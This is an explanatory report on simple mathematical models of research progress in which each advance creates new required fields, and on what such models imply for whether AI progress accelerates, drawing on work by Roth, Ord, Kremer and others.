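# Simple models of research progress in which each advance creates new required subfields, and what they imply for the pace of AI development

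## What is being modelled, and what does it mean for research to accelerate?

Progress in a technology comes from research on its parts. An aircraft improves when its engines, materials and control systems improve, and each of those has its own specialists and unsolved problems. The list of parts can grow, because solving one problem often creates a new one. A small family of mathematical models describes this pattern, and can be used to study whether research as a whole speeds up or slows down when every advance creates new fields that researchers must also master.

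Recent AI development has many examples of advances that created new required subfields. Developers of language models found that larger training runs gave better models. A run on one machine needs hardly any networking, but a run on thousands of chips stalls whenever the links between them are slow, so large-scale networking became a speciality. The runs also used so much text that filtering it became a research subject, and the finished models could do so many things that evaluation, or finding out what a model can do, became another. Developers could not skip any of these subjects, because even superb training methods produce a bad model if the data is bad.

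In these models, a *field* is one line of research whose performance counts toward that of the whole technology. A *required field* is one that developers cannot drop, so weakness in it lowers the performance of the whole technology. An *advance* is a single successful result, which raises the performance of one field. *Research effort* is whatever goes into making advances: people's working time, computing power, and by now a good deal of work by AI systems. Each model computes the technology's *overall performance* (A) from the performance of its fields.

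These toy models deliberately leave out nearly everything to show how one mechanism works. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), a survey of formal models of runaway technological growth, Anders Sandberg argued that the models' predictions may matter less than their use in making assumptions explicit and showing what happens when one is changed. His most solid finding concerned the effect of one such assumption: even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth.

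### Four shapes of growth

"Speeding up" can mean several things, and doubling times are the easiest way to keep them apart.

- *Linear* growth adds the same amount every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
- *Power-law* growth follows a power of time, such as the square or the tenth power. (Linear growth is the special case with power one.) With powers above one, more gets added every year, yet each doubling still takes longer than the last.
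- *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant.
- *Hyperbolic* growth has doubling times that shrink by a fixed factor. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite stretch of time, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, a *finite-time singularity*.

The table starts each curve at 1 and gives each a first doubling of one year.

| Growth | Formula (t in years) | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
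|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Power law (a square) | (1 + 0.414t)² | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t/2) | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years |

The four curves are nearly impossible to tell apart in the first year. But the linear curve takes 15 years to reach 16, while the hyperbolic curve reaches 16 in under two years and goes to infinity at exactly two years.

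One equation covers all four rows. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from a form that economists commonly use, dA/dt = kA^p, in which the speed of growth depends on a power of the level already reached. Setting p = 0 gives linear growth, p between 0 and 1 gives power laws faster than linear, p = 1 gives the exponential and p above 1 gives the hyperbola. The time that A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−p), so as A grows, doubling times lengthen if p is below 1, stay constant if p is 1 and shorten if p is above 1.

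Ord also retells a 1985 example of hyperbolic growth from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years, and that AI running on those computers does the research behind the next doubling. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of year four.

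Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that progress will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it will. The usual reading is that some factor outside the equation takes over before the date at which the model predicts infinity. A hyperbola could still describe a real process well for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

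Some cases fall between the last two rows of the table. If dA/dt = A log A, doubling times shrink forever, but A stays finite at every date (it grows as an exponential of an exponential). And if progress comes in separate steps of fixed length, say one new AI system a year, no singularity is possible however much each step adds, since only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of acceleration, but not, by themselves, of a singularity.

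None of these shapes determines how fast progress is. A quantity that grows 1 percent a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double. Conversely, Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of a runaway process.

### One field that feeds on itself

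Much of the interest in the hyperbolic case goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy called it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, and put the burden of proof on those who expect the explosion. Resolving the dispute requires a statement of how strongly returns must diminish to prevent the explosion, and the computer scientist Aaron Roth gave a very simple one in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speed*.

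Roth's model has a single field. R is the amount of research done so far, and I is the intelligence of an AI system that does its own research. Two assumptions connect them:

dR/dt = I  and  I = f(R).

The model assumes that research proceeds at a rate proportional to the system's intelligence, and that intelligence is a function f of accumulated research R. The whole argument depends on the shape of f. A convenient choice is f(R) = R^α. Doubling the research then doubles the intelligence if α = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if α = 1/2.

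Putting the two together gives dR/dt = R^α. If R starts at 1 and α is not exactly 1, the solution is

R = [1 + (1 − α)t]^(1/(1−α)),  and so  I = [1 + (1 − α)t]^(α/(1−α)).

For α below 1, the bracket grows steadily and I follows a power law in time with exponent α/(1−α). The exponent is 1/2 for α = 1/3, 2 for α = 2/3, and 9 for α = 0.9. At α = 1, the equation becomes dR/dt = R, so R grows exponentially. For α above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(α − 1), where I becomes infinite. This takes 1 unit of time if α = 2 and 10 units if α = 1.1.

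When α = 1/2, intelligence feeds back into research, but growth is not explosive. The formulas reduce to R = (1 + t/2)² and I = 1 + t/2, so intelligence grows linearly. To go from I = 2 to I = 4, the system has to raise R from 4 to 16. At an average speed of 3, those 12 units of research take 4 units of time. The next doubling, to I = 8, needs 48 units of research at an average speed of 6, which takes 8 units of time. This doubling takes twice as long because the system works twice as fast but has four times as much research to do.

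The feedback does help. The self-improving system reaches I = 4 in 6 units of time and I = 8 in 14, while a research team stuck at the starting speed of 1 would need 15 and 63. The gap keeps widening, but each doubling of I still takes the self-improving system longer than the last.

Roth also ran more extreme cases. With f(R) = R, intelligence reaches a number with more than 300 zeros after a thousand steps. With f(R) = log R, it is still below 17 after a million steps. He concluded that an intelligence explosion requires machine design to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely.

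Roth's threshold is sound, and later work uses it too. Doubling R doubles I α times, so α is the single-field version of the returns parameter r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where progress accelerates if and only if r is above 1. His view of which α is natural is weaker. Readers of the post objected that α = 1 is not an extreme case. One wrote that a clever trick more plausibly raises efficiency by 10 percent than by one fixed unit, and Roth granted that linear feedback becomes more plausible if breakthroughs are multiplicative in this way.

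If every unit of research multiplies intelligence by the same factor, then I = e^(sR), where s is the gain per advance on a logarithmic scale (0.1 is about 10 percent). Combined with dR/dt = I, this gives dI/dt = sI², which is hyperbolic growth. A system that takes nine days to make its first breakthrough and gets 10 percent faster with each one would make infinitely many in 99 days. The same pair of equations therefore gives slow or explosive progress depending on whether each discovery adds to intelligence or multiplies it. Multiplication is an ordinary assumption, so something else would have to slow progress down. In the many-field model, the new fields that each advance creates might do this.

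Another reply was that Roth's system gets smarter but never gets more hardware. In a standard growth model, output can also go into building more machines. A singularity is then possible even with strongly diminishing returns to research, although the need to build things would probably stretch the process over years.

### Acceleration on which scale?

The most awkward comment under the post was that the shape of the curve depends on how intelligence, I, is measured. If I grows exponentially, then log I, which is also a measure of intelligence, grows linearly. Likewise, the straight line at α = 1/2 becomes an exponential if the vertical axis shows e^I instead of I, even though the machine hasn't changed.

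This happens with real measurements. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. An Elo rating is in essence the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have therefore grown exponentially, as Ord notes, and it is unclear which description of their progress is better.

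General measures of AI have the same trouble. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale, on which the estimated capabilities of AI models rise linearly over time. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in 50% of attempts. This has grown exponentially or faster. Readers would form quite different ideas of where AI is heading depending on which of the two charts they saw.

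In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so an exponential fit to those numbers would mean an exponential of an exponential in actual task length. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures. The best description across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For the time horizons, that amounts to a switch from one exponential to a faster one. This is a real acceleration, but it is a single change of pace rather than a continuing acceleration. Several other upward-bending curves fitted nearly as well.

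Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord uses this to argue that the choice of measure affects the threshold for a singularity much less than it affects the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth. But there are exceptions. A system's average time between mistakes can go to infinity on the day its share of correct answers reaches 100 percent, even if nothing unusual happens that day.

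A model with feedback also restricts the choice of scale more than the comment suggests. In dR/dt = I, intelligence is the speed at which research gets done. Replacing I with log I means rewriting the equation to match, and the amount of research done by a given date stays the same. A benchmark score has no known relation to research speed until somebody measures how much a higher score speeds up research. Once performance has a scale tied to research speed, we can define research as accelerating when overall performance takes less time to double than it did before, and slowing when it takes more. Squaring the measure doesn't change whether research counts as accelerating or slowing, since a quantity and its square speed up and slow down together, but taking logarithms can reverse the result.

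## What happens to progress when every advance adds fields that must also improve?

New required fields slow progress because each field then contributes a smaller share of overall performance. When a technology depends on ten fields, a 10 percent improvement in one of them raises overall performance by about 1 percent. When it depends on twenty, the same improvement raises it by about 0.5 percent. But there is also feedback that speeds progress, because a better technology helps researchers make their next advances sooner. Simple algebra can show which effect is stronger. The equations are an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and nobody has fitted them to data.

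### The model, line by line

Start with N required fields whose performances are P₁, P₂ and so on, all equal to 1 at the beginning. Overall performance A is their geometric mean, so its logarithm is a plain average:

ln A = (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … )/N.

If every field gets 10 percent better, so does A. A strong field can offset a weak one unless the weak field is at zero, which would bring A to zero. The fields therefore have mild *complementarity*, the degree to which strength in one field cannot make up for weakness in another.

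Researchers spread their effort evenly over the fields. Each advance adds s to the log performance of one field, and therefore s/N to ln A.

Each advance also creates b new required fields on average. This *spawning rate* can be a fraction: at b = 0.05, one new field appears for every 20 advances. A new field starts at the current average, so A does not move when it appears. (Fields that start from nothing would pull A down at once.) If there were N₀ fields to begin with, then after K advances there are

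N = N₀ + bK.

The first advance adds s/N₀ to ln A, the next adds s/(N₀ + b), the one after that s/(N₀ + 2b), and so on. Over many advances the sum is very close to an integral, which gives

ln A = (s/b)·ln(1 + bK/N₀),  and so  A = (1 + bK/N₀)^(s/b).

With s = 0.1, b = 0.05 and N₀ = 10, there are 20 fields after 200 advances, and A is 2², or 4. If no new fields had appeared, the same 200 advances would have raised A to about 7.4. After 1,000 advances, A is 36 with new fields and about 22,000 without them. The new fields change performance from an exponential function of the number of advances to a power of that number.

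Feedback enters through the pace of research. Suppose researchers make c advances a year at the start, and that this number rises with overall performance:

dK/dt = c·A^φ.

The exponent φ is the *feedback strength*. At φ = 0, better technology does not speed up research. At φ = 0.5, researchers make 41 percent more advances a year when A doubles, and at φ = 1 they make twice as many.

The growth rate of A is the gain per advance, s/N, times the number of advances a year. Turning the formula for A round gives N = N₀·A^(b/s), so

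(1/A)·dA/dt = (sc/N₀)·A^(φ − b/s).

The exponent φ − b/s decides the shape of progress:

- If φs is below b, the growth rate falls as A rises, and A follows a power law in time.
- If φs equals b, the growth rate stays at sc/N₀ for ever, and A grows exponentially.
- If φs is above b, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at the date t = N₀/(c(φs − b)).

Outside the exponential case, the full solution is A = [1 + (b/s − φ)(sc/N₀)t]^(1/(b/s − φ)).

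### Why new fields act like diminishing returns

In the model, the thousandth advance takes the same work as the first and improves its own field by the same 10 percent. But each further rise in A needs more advances, so someone who saw only the total work done and the overall performance would conclude that progress was getting harder.

The relation N = N₀·A^(b/s) means that each doubling of A multiplies the number of fields by 2^(b/s), and the number of advances needed for the next 1 percent increase in A grows by the same factor. With b/s = 0.5, that factor is 1.41. A single field in which research productivity falls as A^(−0.5) would fit the same data, and measurements of A and research effort alone could not distinguish the two descriptions. So b/s is the strength of the diminishing returns, and progress accelerates when φ, the strength of the feedback, is larger than b/s.

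The table uses the numbers above with ten advances a year at the start (c = 10).

| Feedback strength φ | A after 20 years | A after 100 years | Years taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6, 23.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 150 | 7.6, 9.0, 10.7, 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | about 22,000 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 1 | infinite | – | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 |

The row for φ = 0.5 has the same values as a technology with no spawning and no feedback, which also reaches 7.4 and then about 22,000, because the two effects cancel exactly at this threshold. By year 100 there are nearly 1,500 fields instead of ten, but researchers also make nearly 1,500 advances a year, so each field still gets one a year, as it did at the start. With φ = 0, sixty fields share ten advances a year by then, so each gets one only every six years.

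With φ = 1, A is 4 after ten years, 16 after fifteen and 400 after nineteen, and the singularity falls at year 20.

These differences take a long time to show. After five years, A is between 1.6 and 1.8 in all four rows. A forecaster with a short, noisy record could not tell which row it came from, even though A reaches a singularity in one row and takes a century to reach 36 in another.

### Back to the single-field model

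With φ = 1, this model is equivalent to Roth's single-field model, with the number of fields relative to the start, N/N₀, in place of his accumulated research R, and s/b in place of his exponent α. Roth doubted that machine design could escape diminishing returns. In the many-field version, returns diminish if each advance adds more new required fields, on average, than it adds to log performance. If each advance raises performance by 10 percent, one new field for every ten advances is enough to prevent acceleration.

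The earlier example of a system that gets 10 percent faster with each breakthrough comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Roth quotes. Alexander imagined an AI that starts at forty breakthroughs a year. Without spawning (and with s = 0.1 and φ = 1), the AI's speed becomes infinite in about three months. If one breakthrough in twenty creates a new required field, it takes six months. At one in ten, the speed never becomes infinite but doubles every nine weeks. At one in five, it grows linearly and is only 41 times the starting value after ten years. These cases differ only in how often a breakthrough creates new work that the developers can't skip, and Alexander's example doesn't specify that rate.

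For large K, each doubling of the number of advances doubles research speed φs/b times. The ratio φs/b is this model's version of the returns parameter in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*.

With b = 0, any positive feedback leads to a singularity. *Modelling Continuous Progress* retells a model of this kind that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published in 2008. He assumed that computer speed grows exponentially with the total research time spent on it, and then supposed that the researchers run on those computers.

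The post added a gradual phase-in of feedback to a version of the model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, letting the share of an AI system's intelligence that can go into improving itself rise along an S-curve. In one run, which the author scaled to the world economy (an "irresponsible assumption", he admitted), the doubling time fell from about 23 years to nine, then four, then about one. When the feedback switched on suddenly instead, two 23-year doublings were followed by a one-year doubling with no warning. In the many-field model, φ could rise gradually too. Progress would then slow at first, begin to speed up while φ was still below b/s, and return to its starting rate when φ reached b/s. A long record of slowing progress would therefore not rule out later acceleration.

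### Growing effort from outside

So far the only source of extra research has been the technology itself. In practice people also hire more researchers and spend more money. Suppose there is no feedback (φ = 0), but effort grows at a rate n, so that the number of advances a year is c·e^(nt). The number of fields ends up growing at the rate n too, and since A is (N/N₀)^(s/b), its long-run growth rate is

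n·s/b.

With s/b = 2, effort that grows 5 percent a year supports growth of 10 percent a year in performance. If effort grows only 2 percent a year, performance initially grows 10 percent a year because there are few fields, but its growth rate then falls towards 4 percent. Feedback below the threshold raises the long-run rate to n/(b/s − φ), so 5 percent growth in effort supports 20 percent growth in performance if φ is 0.25.

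Steady exponential progress therefore has two possible explanations in this model. Either φs equals b, which would be a coincidence, or effort is growing and feedback is too weak to dominate. Only under the second explanation does progress slow when effort stops growing. In the φ = 0 example, if effort stops growing after decades of 10 percent growth, performance growth begins to fall immediately and is down to 5 percent twenty years later.

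Magnus Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* describes a similar world in words. In the model he finds more plausible, progress depends on an ever larger network of tools, from scientific instruments to mining equipment. Many of these tools are bottlenecks, and human cognitive ability is only one bottleneck among many. He expects technology to keep growing roughly along its existing trend, even if AI surpasses all human cognitive abilities. The equations only partly support his conclusion. A growing list of bottlenecks does weaken an explosion, but by itself it leads to slowing progress rather than trend growth. Trend growth also requires inputs that keep growing at about their past rate, and much of Vinding's disagreement with his opponents is about whether AI would change that rate.

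### The closest posted models

No posted or published model seems to have exactly this form. The closest is *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, a downloadable program that its author posted on the forum LessWrong. It simulates a civilisation working through a large set of research projects, each of which is a list of tasks of various types. Every finished project brings a bonus that makes new types of task possible and speeds up some old ones. The program draws the projects, task speeds and bonuses at random, mostly from exponential distributions.

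The simulation also has diminishing returns. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks and more kinds of task. Each bonus gives random speeds for a random set of tasks, and a speed counts only if it beats the current best for that task, so improvements become rarer as the civilisation gets faster. Users can choose whether the civilisation works on every available project, a fixed 100 at a time, or a number that grows with its past successes or the state of its technology.

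In the author's runs, the number of completed projects grew exponentially or faster. Some runs followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart, then turned almost vertical. Progress sometimes stagnated, but only very early. The share of tasks that research had sped up rose from 0 to 100 percent in a jumpy but roughly straight line, so the same run looked quite different depending on the measure. Changing the settings affected how long everything took but rarely the shape of the curves.

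The author was most surprised that singularities still appeared with a fixed research budget. The many-field model suggests why. Fixing the budget removes growth from outside (n = 0), but better technology still shortens the tasks, so a team of constant size finishes more projects each year. This effect corresponds to a positive φ, and φ stayed positive in every setting.

The civilisation in the simulation can also skip a project that needs a new type of task if something easier is available, whereas every required field in the many-field model must improve. Extra optional projects can only help, so it isn't surprising that new types of task never stalled progress in the simulation. Its results are therefore poor evidence about technologies in which the new work is compulsory.

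They are weak evidence in other ways too. The author had made only a handful of runs, had not compared them systematically, and worried that the outcome depended on hastily chosen probability distributions. In the comments under *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, one reader pointed out that the model has no time scale, so stagnation could be one year or 100,000 years away. The author agreed that the model could not predict dates, but hoped it might support the more general inference that after a long period of exponential growth, acceleration is more likely than a slowdown unless nearly every field is close to its physical limits. The example of growing effort is a counterexample, because growth there can be perfectly exponential for a century and then slow down when budgets stop rising, with every field still far from any limit.

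*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology with a fixed number of components instead. Each component forms a cluster with the components that depend on it. Each attempted innovation assigns new random costs to a whole cluster, and the change is kept only if the cluster's total cost falls. Costs then decline as a power of the number of attempts, and more slowly for designs with larger clusters. Because improvements are rare once a cluster's cost is low, random search produces power-law progress even when the number of components stays fixed. Power-law progress therefore doesn't show that new fields are appearing.

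### What changes if the assumptions change

The result is most sensitive to the assumption that b is constant. If the spawning rate is instead proportional to the number of fields N, perhaps because every advance must be compatible with everything else, then N grows exponentially with the number of advances. The gains to ln A shrink so fast that their total is finite. Starting from the same b = 0.05, performance never exceeds 7.4, however strong the feedback. Any steady power-law rise in b with N also puts a ceiling on performance, though the ceiling may be too high to matter. If b rises only as N^0.1, it is about 485 million.

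A falling b has the opposite effect. *Science is mining not foraging* compares research to digging through rock, where removing some rock exposes more. On a line, digging exposes exactly as much new rock as it removes. On a plane, the exposed edge gets longer as the hole grows, so more researchers can work side by side. But when the area of a round hole grows a hundredfold, its edge grows only tenfold. If every metre of edge were a required field, each advance would create fewer new fields than the one before, b/s would shrink towards zero, and any positive φ would eventually be enough for a singularity. (The post, more hopefully, treats the exposed rock as an opportunity.) Fields can also disappear, because researchers finish or automate them. b is therefore a net figure, new fields minus closed ones, and if fields close as fast as they open, the drag disappears.

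Assuming a constant s is generous, because it implies that the hundredth advance in a field brings as much as the first. A comment on *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs* suggested a less generous picture, in which knowledge approaches a fixed maximum and each hour of work closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. We can model this by letting each field improve by at most a factor of 2.7, with each advance closing a tenth of the remaining gap in log performance. The first advance in a new field then still improves that field by about 10 percent. Without new fields, A can never exceed 2.7.

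If new fields appear at b = 0.05, each with its own room for improvement above the current average, A can grow without limit. But the average gain per advance settles at a third of its starting value, which raises b/s from 0.5 to 1.5. Feedback of φ = 1, which gave a singularity in year 20 when s was constant, is then no longer enough for even exponential growth. Shrinking gains therefore slow progress and make new fields the only source of continued progress.

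*When do ideas get easier to find* describes a model of the growth of basic research that the physicist and historian of science Gerald Holton proposed in 1962 (*Scientific Research and Scholarship*). He first compared researchers to explorers in an ocean with a limited number of islands. As finds become known, more explorers arrive, the remaining islands run out faster, and interest fades. Holton thought this fitted narrow topics such as the magnetic effect of electric currents, which produced a burst of work from 1820 but had stopped yielding fundamental results by 1873. For science as a whole, he added branches to the model, since an apparent island may turn out to be part of a larger land mass. His best numerical example was the particle accelerator. The performance of individual designs levelled off quickly, but performance across all designs rose exponentially because new ones kept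 arriving. This supports the idea that gains shrink within a field, but it is weaker evidence about required fields, because physicists who had a better type of accelerator did not have to keep improving the old one.

The model also implicitly assumes that there is no limit to how much research a field can absorb. In the φ = 1 example, each field gets one advance a year at first, two by year 10 and ten by year 18, and the number goes to infinity at year 20. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to the same feature in standard models of automated research, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If the ability to use many researchers at once improves too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. The many-field model gives that result if no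 field can absorb more than, say, ten advances a year. The growth rate of A then cannot exceed ten times s, so from year 18 growth is exponential, with performance multiplying by 2.7 every year, and there is no singularity. Progress is still extremely fast, and the number of fields still grows.

When every advance adds the same s, effort doesn't have to be spread evenly, because ln A is a plain average and A is the same whichever field gets the advance. Researchers who concentrate on fields with larger gains will raise the average s and move the result towards acceleration. But if gains shrink within each field, crowding into a few fields will move the result away from acceleration.

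This indifference comes from the way the model computes A. Suppose ten fields receive 100 advances and no new fields appear. If researchers spread the advances evenly, every field reaches 2.7, and so does A. If they concentrate them in five fields, those reach 7.4, the other five stay at 1, and A is still 2.7. Few engineers would accept the same reasoning for an aircraft, where it would rate one with superb engines and unimproved brakes as highly as one improved throughout.

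## What if the weakest field holds back the whole?

The aircraft with superb engines and unimproved brakes scores highly in the core model only because of how the model averages the fields. With other averages, a weak field lowers the overall score much more. Suppose nine fields have a performance of 100 and a new tenth field has a performance of 1. The table gives overall performance under four rules, and the result of doubling performance in either the new field or one of the old ones.

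| Rule for overall performance | A | A if the new field doubles | A if one old field doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90.1 | 90.2 | 100.1 |
| Geometric mean | 63.1 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 9.2 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the arithmetic mean, developers could almost ignore the new field. With the geometric mean, which the core model uses, doubling any field raises A by 7 percent. With the harmonic mean, doubling the new field raises A by 85 percent, while doubling an old one raises it by less than half a percent. With the minimum, work on the old fields doesn't raise A until the new one catches up.

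A single formula covers all four rules:

A = [(P₁^ρ + P₂^ρ + …)/N]^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and ρ = −1 the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric, 1/2 for the harmonic and 0 for the minimum. If improving one field becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, developers who want a given A at the lowest cost will raise the ratio of the first field's performance to the second's by σ percent, so a low σ means the fields are strong complements.

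The best-known model with strong complementarity comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. If ten tasks each succeed 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed 60 percent of the time. Raising each task to 99 percent raises the overall success rate to 90 percent. With a hundred tasks, the same improvement raises it from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. Small differences in skill therefore become large differences in output, and Kremer used this to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

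There is some evidence of this in whole industries. The working paper *Bottlenecks Sectoral Imbalances and the US Productivity Slowdown* estimates that uneven productivity growth among an industry's suppliers slows the industry itself. It estimates that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if growth had stayed as even as it was in 1977–1987. These estimates concern firms that buy from one another, and σ could be quite different between research fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the same property as deciding whether labour, data or computing power becomes a bottleneck in AI research.

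### A ceiling for fields that start from scratch

In the core model, new fields start at the current average and researchers spread their effort evenly, so all fields stay at the same level. When all fields are equal, every type of mean gives the same result, so the threshold for acceleration would be the same for any σ. Complementarity starts to matter when new fields are weaker than old ones.

Suppose, then, that every new field starts at a fixed log performance q₀, however good the rest of the technology has become. The N₀ original fields start there too, and A is still the geometric mean. Each advance adds s to the sum of the fields' log performances, and the b new fields it creates bring b·q₀ with them. After K advances, the sum is (N₀ + bK)q₀ + sK. Dividing by the number of fields gives

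ln A = q₀ + sK/(N₀ + bK).

As K grows, N₀ matters less, and the fraction approaches s/b from below. Average log performance therefore approaches q₀ + s/b but never exceeds it, however much research anyone does. With s = 0.1, b = 0.05 and q₀ = 0, the limit is 2, so A never exceeds e², or about 7.4 times the level of an untouched field.

One new field appears for every 20 advances, so the average field never receives more than 20 advances, and 20 gains of 0.1 add up to 2. With ten fields at the start, A is 2.7 after 200 advances, 5.3 after 1,000 and 7.1 after 10,000. In the core model, A is 4, 36 and about 2,600 at the same points.

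Feedback can't break this ceiling, because φ affects only how quickly the advances arrive. With ten advances a year at the start and φ = 1, the core model reached infinity in year 20. Here A is only about 4.2 in that year and 6.9 in year 100. (Without feedback it would be 2.7 and 5.3.)

Stronger complementarity cannot help, because the harmonic mean and the minimum are never above the geometric mean. If researchers spread effort evenly, the harmonic mean settles at 3 and the minimum stays at 1, because there is always some field that nobody has worked on yet. If they work on the weakest fields first, the harmonic mean also rises towards 7.4, while the minimum falls to 1 each time a new field appears and climbs back just before the next one. But if σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, because researchers can put every advance into one field, whose performance grows exponentially with K while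 the number of fields grows only linearly.

If a new field drags performance down, developers will often keep using the old version until the field is good enough, so the drop from 100 to 63 in the opening example need never show up in a product. But waiting doesn't raise the ceiling if the new field is required, because the field still takes up its share of the advances. Favouring advances that create few new fields would help more, if developers can do it, because that lowers b and raises the ceiling.

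Knowledge carried over from old fields also raises the ceiling on A. Suppose a new field starts halfway between zero and the current average log performance. The limit on ln A doubles to 4, and the ceiling on A rises to about 55. If it starts nine-tenths of the way up, the ceiling is about 485 million. If new fields instead start at half the current average performance, rather than half its logarithm, there is no ceiling. A then grows as the number of fields to the power 1.3, compared with 2 in the core model, and the feedback needed for acceleration rises from φ = 0.5 to about 0.77. For a real technology, it therefore matters whether new specialities start a fixed distance behind the old ones or from nothing.

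Larger gains per advance also raise the ceiling. Doubling s to 0.2 squares it, which again brings it to about 55, but only gains that keep growing would remove it.

Fields that drop out help less than they did when new fields started at the average. Then, each closed field cancelled a new one, but now the effect depends on which fields close. Closing fields at random doesn't change the average, so the ceiling stays the same. Closing the oldest fields lowers the ceiling, because undeveloped fields replace the most developed ones. The ceiling rises if weak fields disappear. For example, if half of all new fields become unnecessary before anyone has worked on them, b is effectively 0.025 and the ceiling is 55.

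Like the core model, the ceiling is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data. Related results in the literature on automation include Amdahl's law in computing and the limit on research capacity that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives for AI research in which some tasks still need people. Published models of technologies with many parts mostly attribute the difficulty instead to how the parts depend on one another.

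### Parts that have to change together

In the cluster model of *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, by James McNerney and three co-authors, engineers redesign a component and the d − 1 others that depend on it. Each gets a new random cost, and the engineers keep the changes only if the total cost of these d components falls. A component could be a machine part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

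The case of a single component (d = 1) shows where the power law comes from. If each attempt produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of getting one lower than the current cost c is c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.01, one in a hundred. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

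A cluster of d components has to produce a low total all at once, and the chance of that shrinks as the d-th power of its cost. The general result is

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are (it equals 1 in the example above). With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d = 1, but only brings it down to 79 percent if d = 3 and to 84 percent if d = 4.

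The exponent doesn't depend on the number of components. A machine with a thousand parts takes longer to start improving than one with ten, but if d is the same, both eventually follow a power law with the same exponent. This is consistent with the many-field model, in which the shape of the curve depends on growth in the number of fields, not on the number itself.

The components are complements because their costs add up. If we define a component's performance as 1/cost, the total cost corresponds to the harmonic mean of the components' performances. A component that improves slowly eventually accounts for nearly all of the total cost, so it becomes a bottleneck. A component's rate of improvement depends on the smallest cluster that contains it, because smaller clusters are easier to improve. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves the slowest, and the size of that cluster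 replaces d in the exponent.

Bottlenecks also determine whether progress is smooth. In one simulated design with seven components, the smallest cluster containing the worst component had four members, while the next worst component belonged to a cluster of two. Total cost stayed nearly flat for long periods, then fell sharply whenever the worst component improved. In another design, four components were tied for worst, and cost fell steadily because their improvements averaged out.

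The evidence from real costs is weaker than the mathematics. McNerney and his co-authors fitted power laws to the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. They also noted that industrial costs typically fall by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which matches γd = 3. But cumulative production is only a stand-in for attempts, and γ is hard to measure separately, so γd can be chosen to match almost any slope. The fits therefore support the power law but not the explanation for it. A better test, which they proposed but did not carry out, would calculate d from engineers' charts of which parts depend on which and compare it with the speed of improvement.

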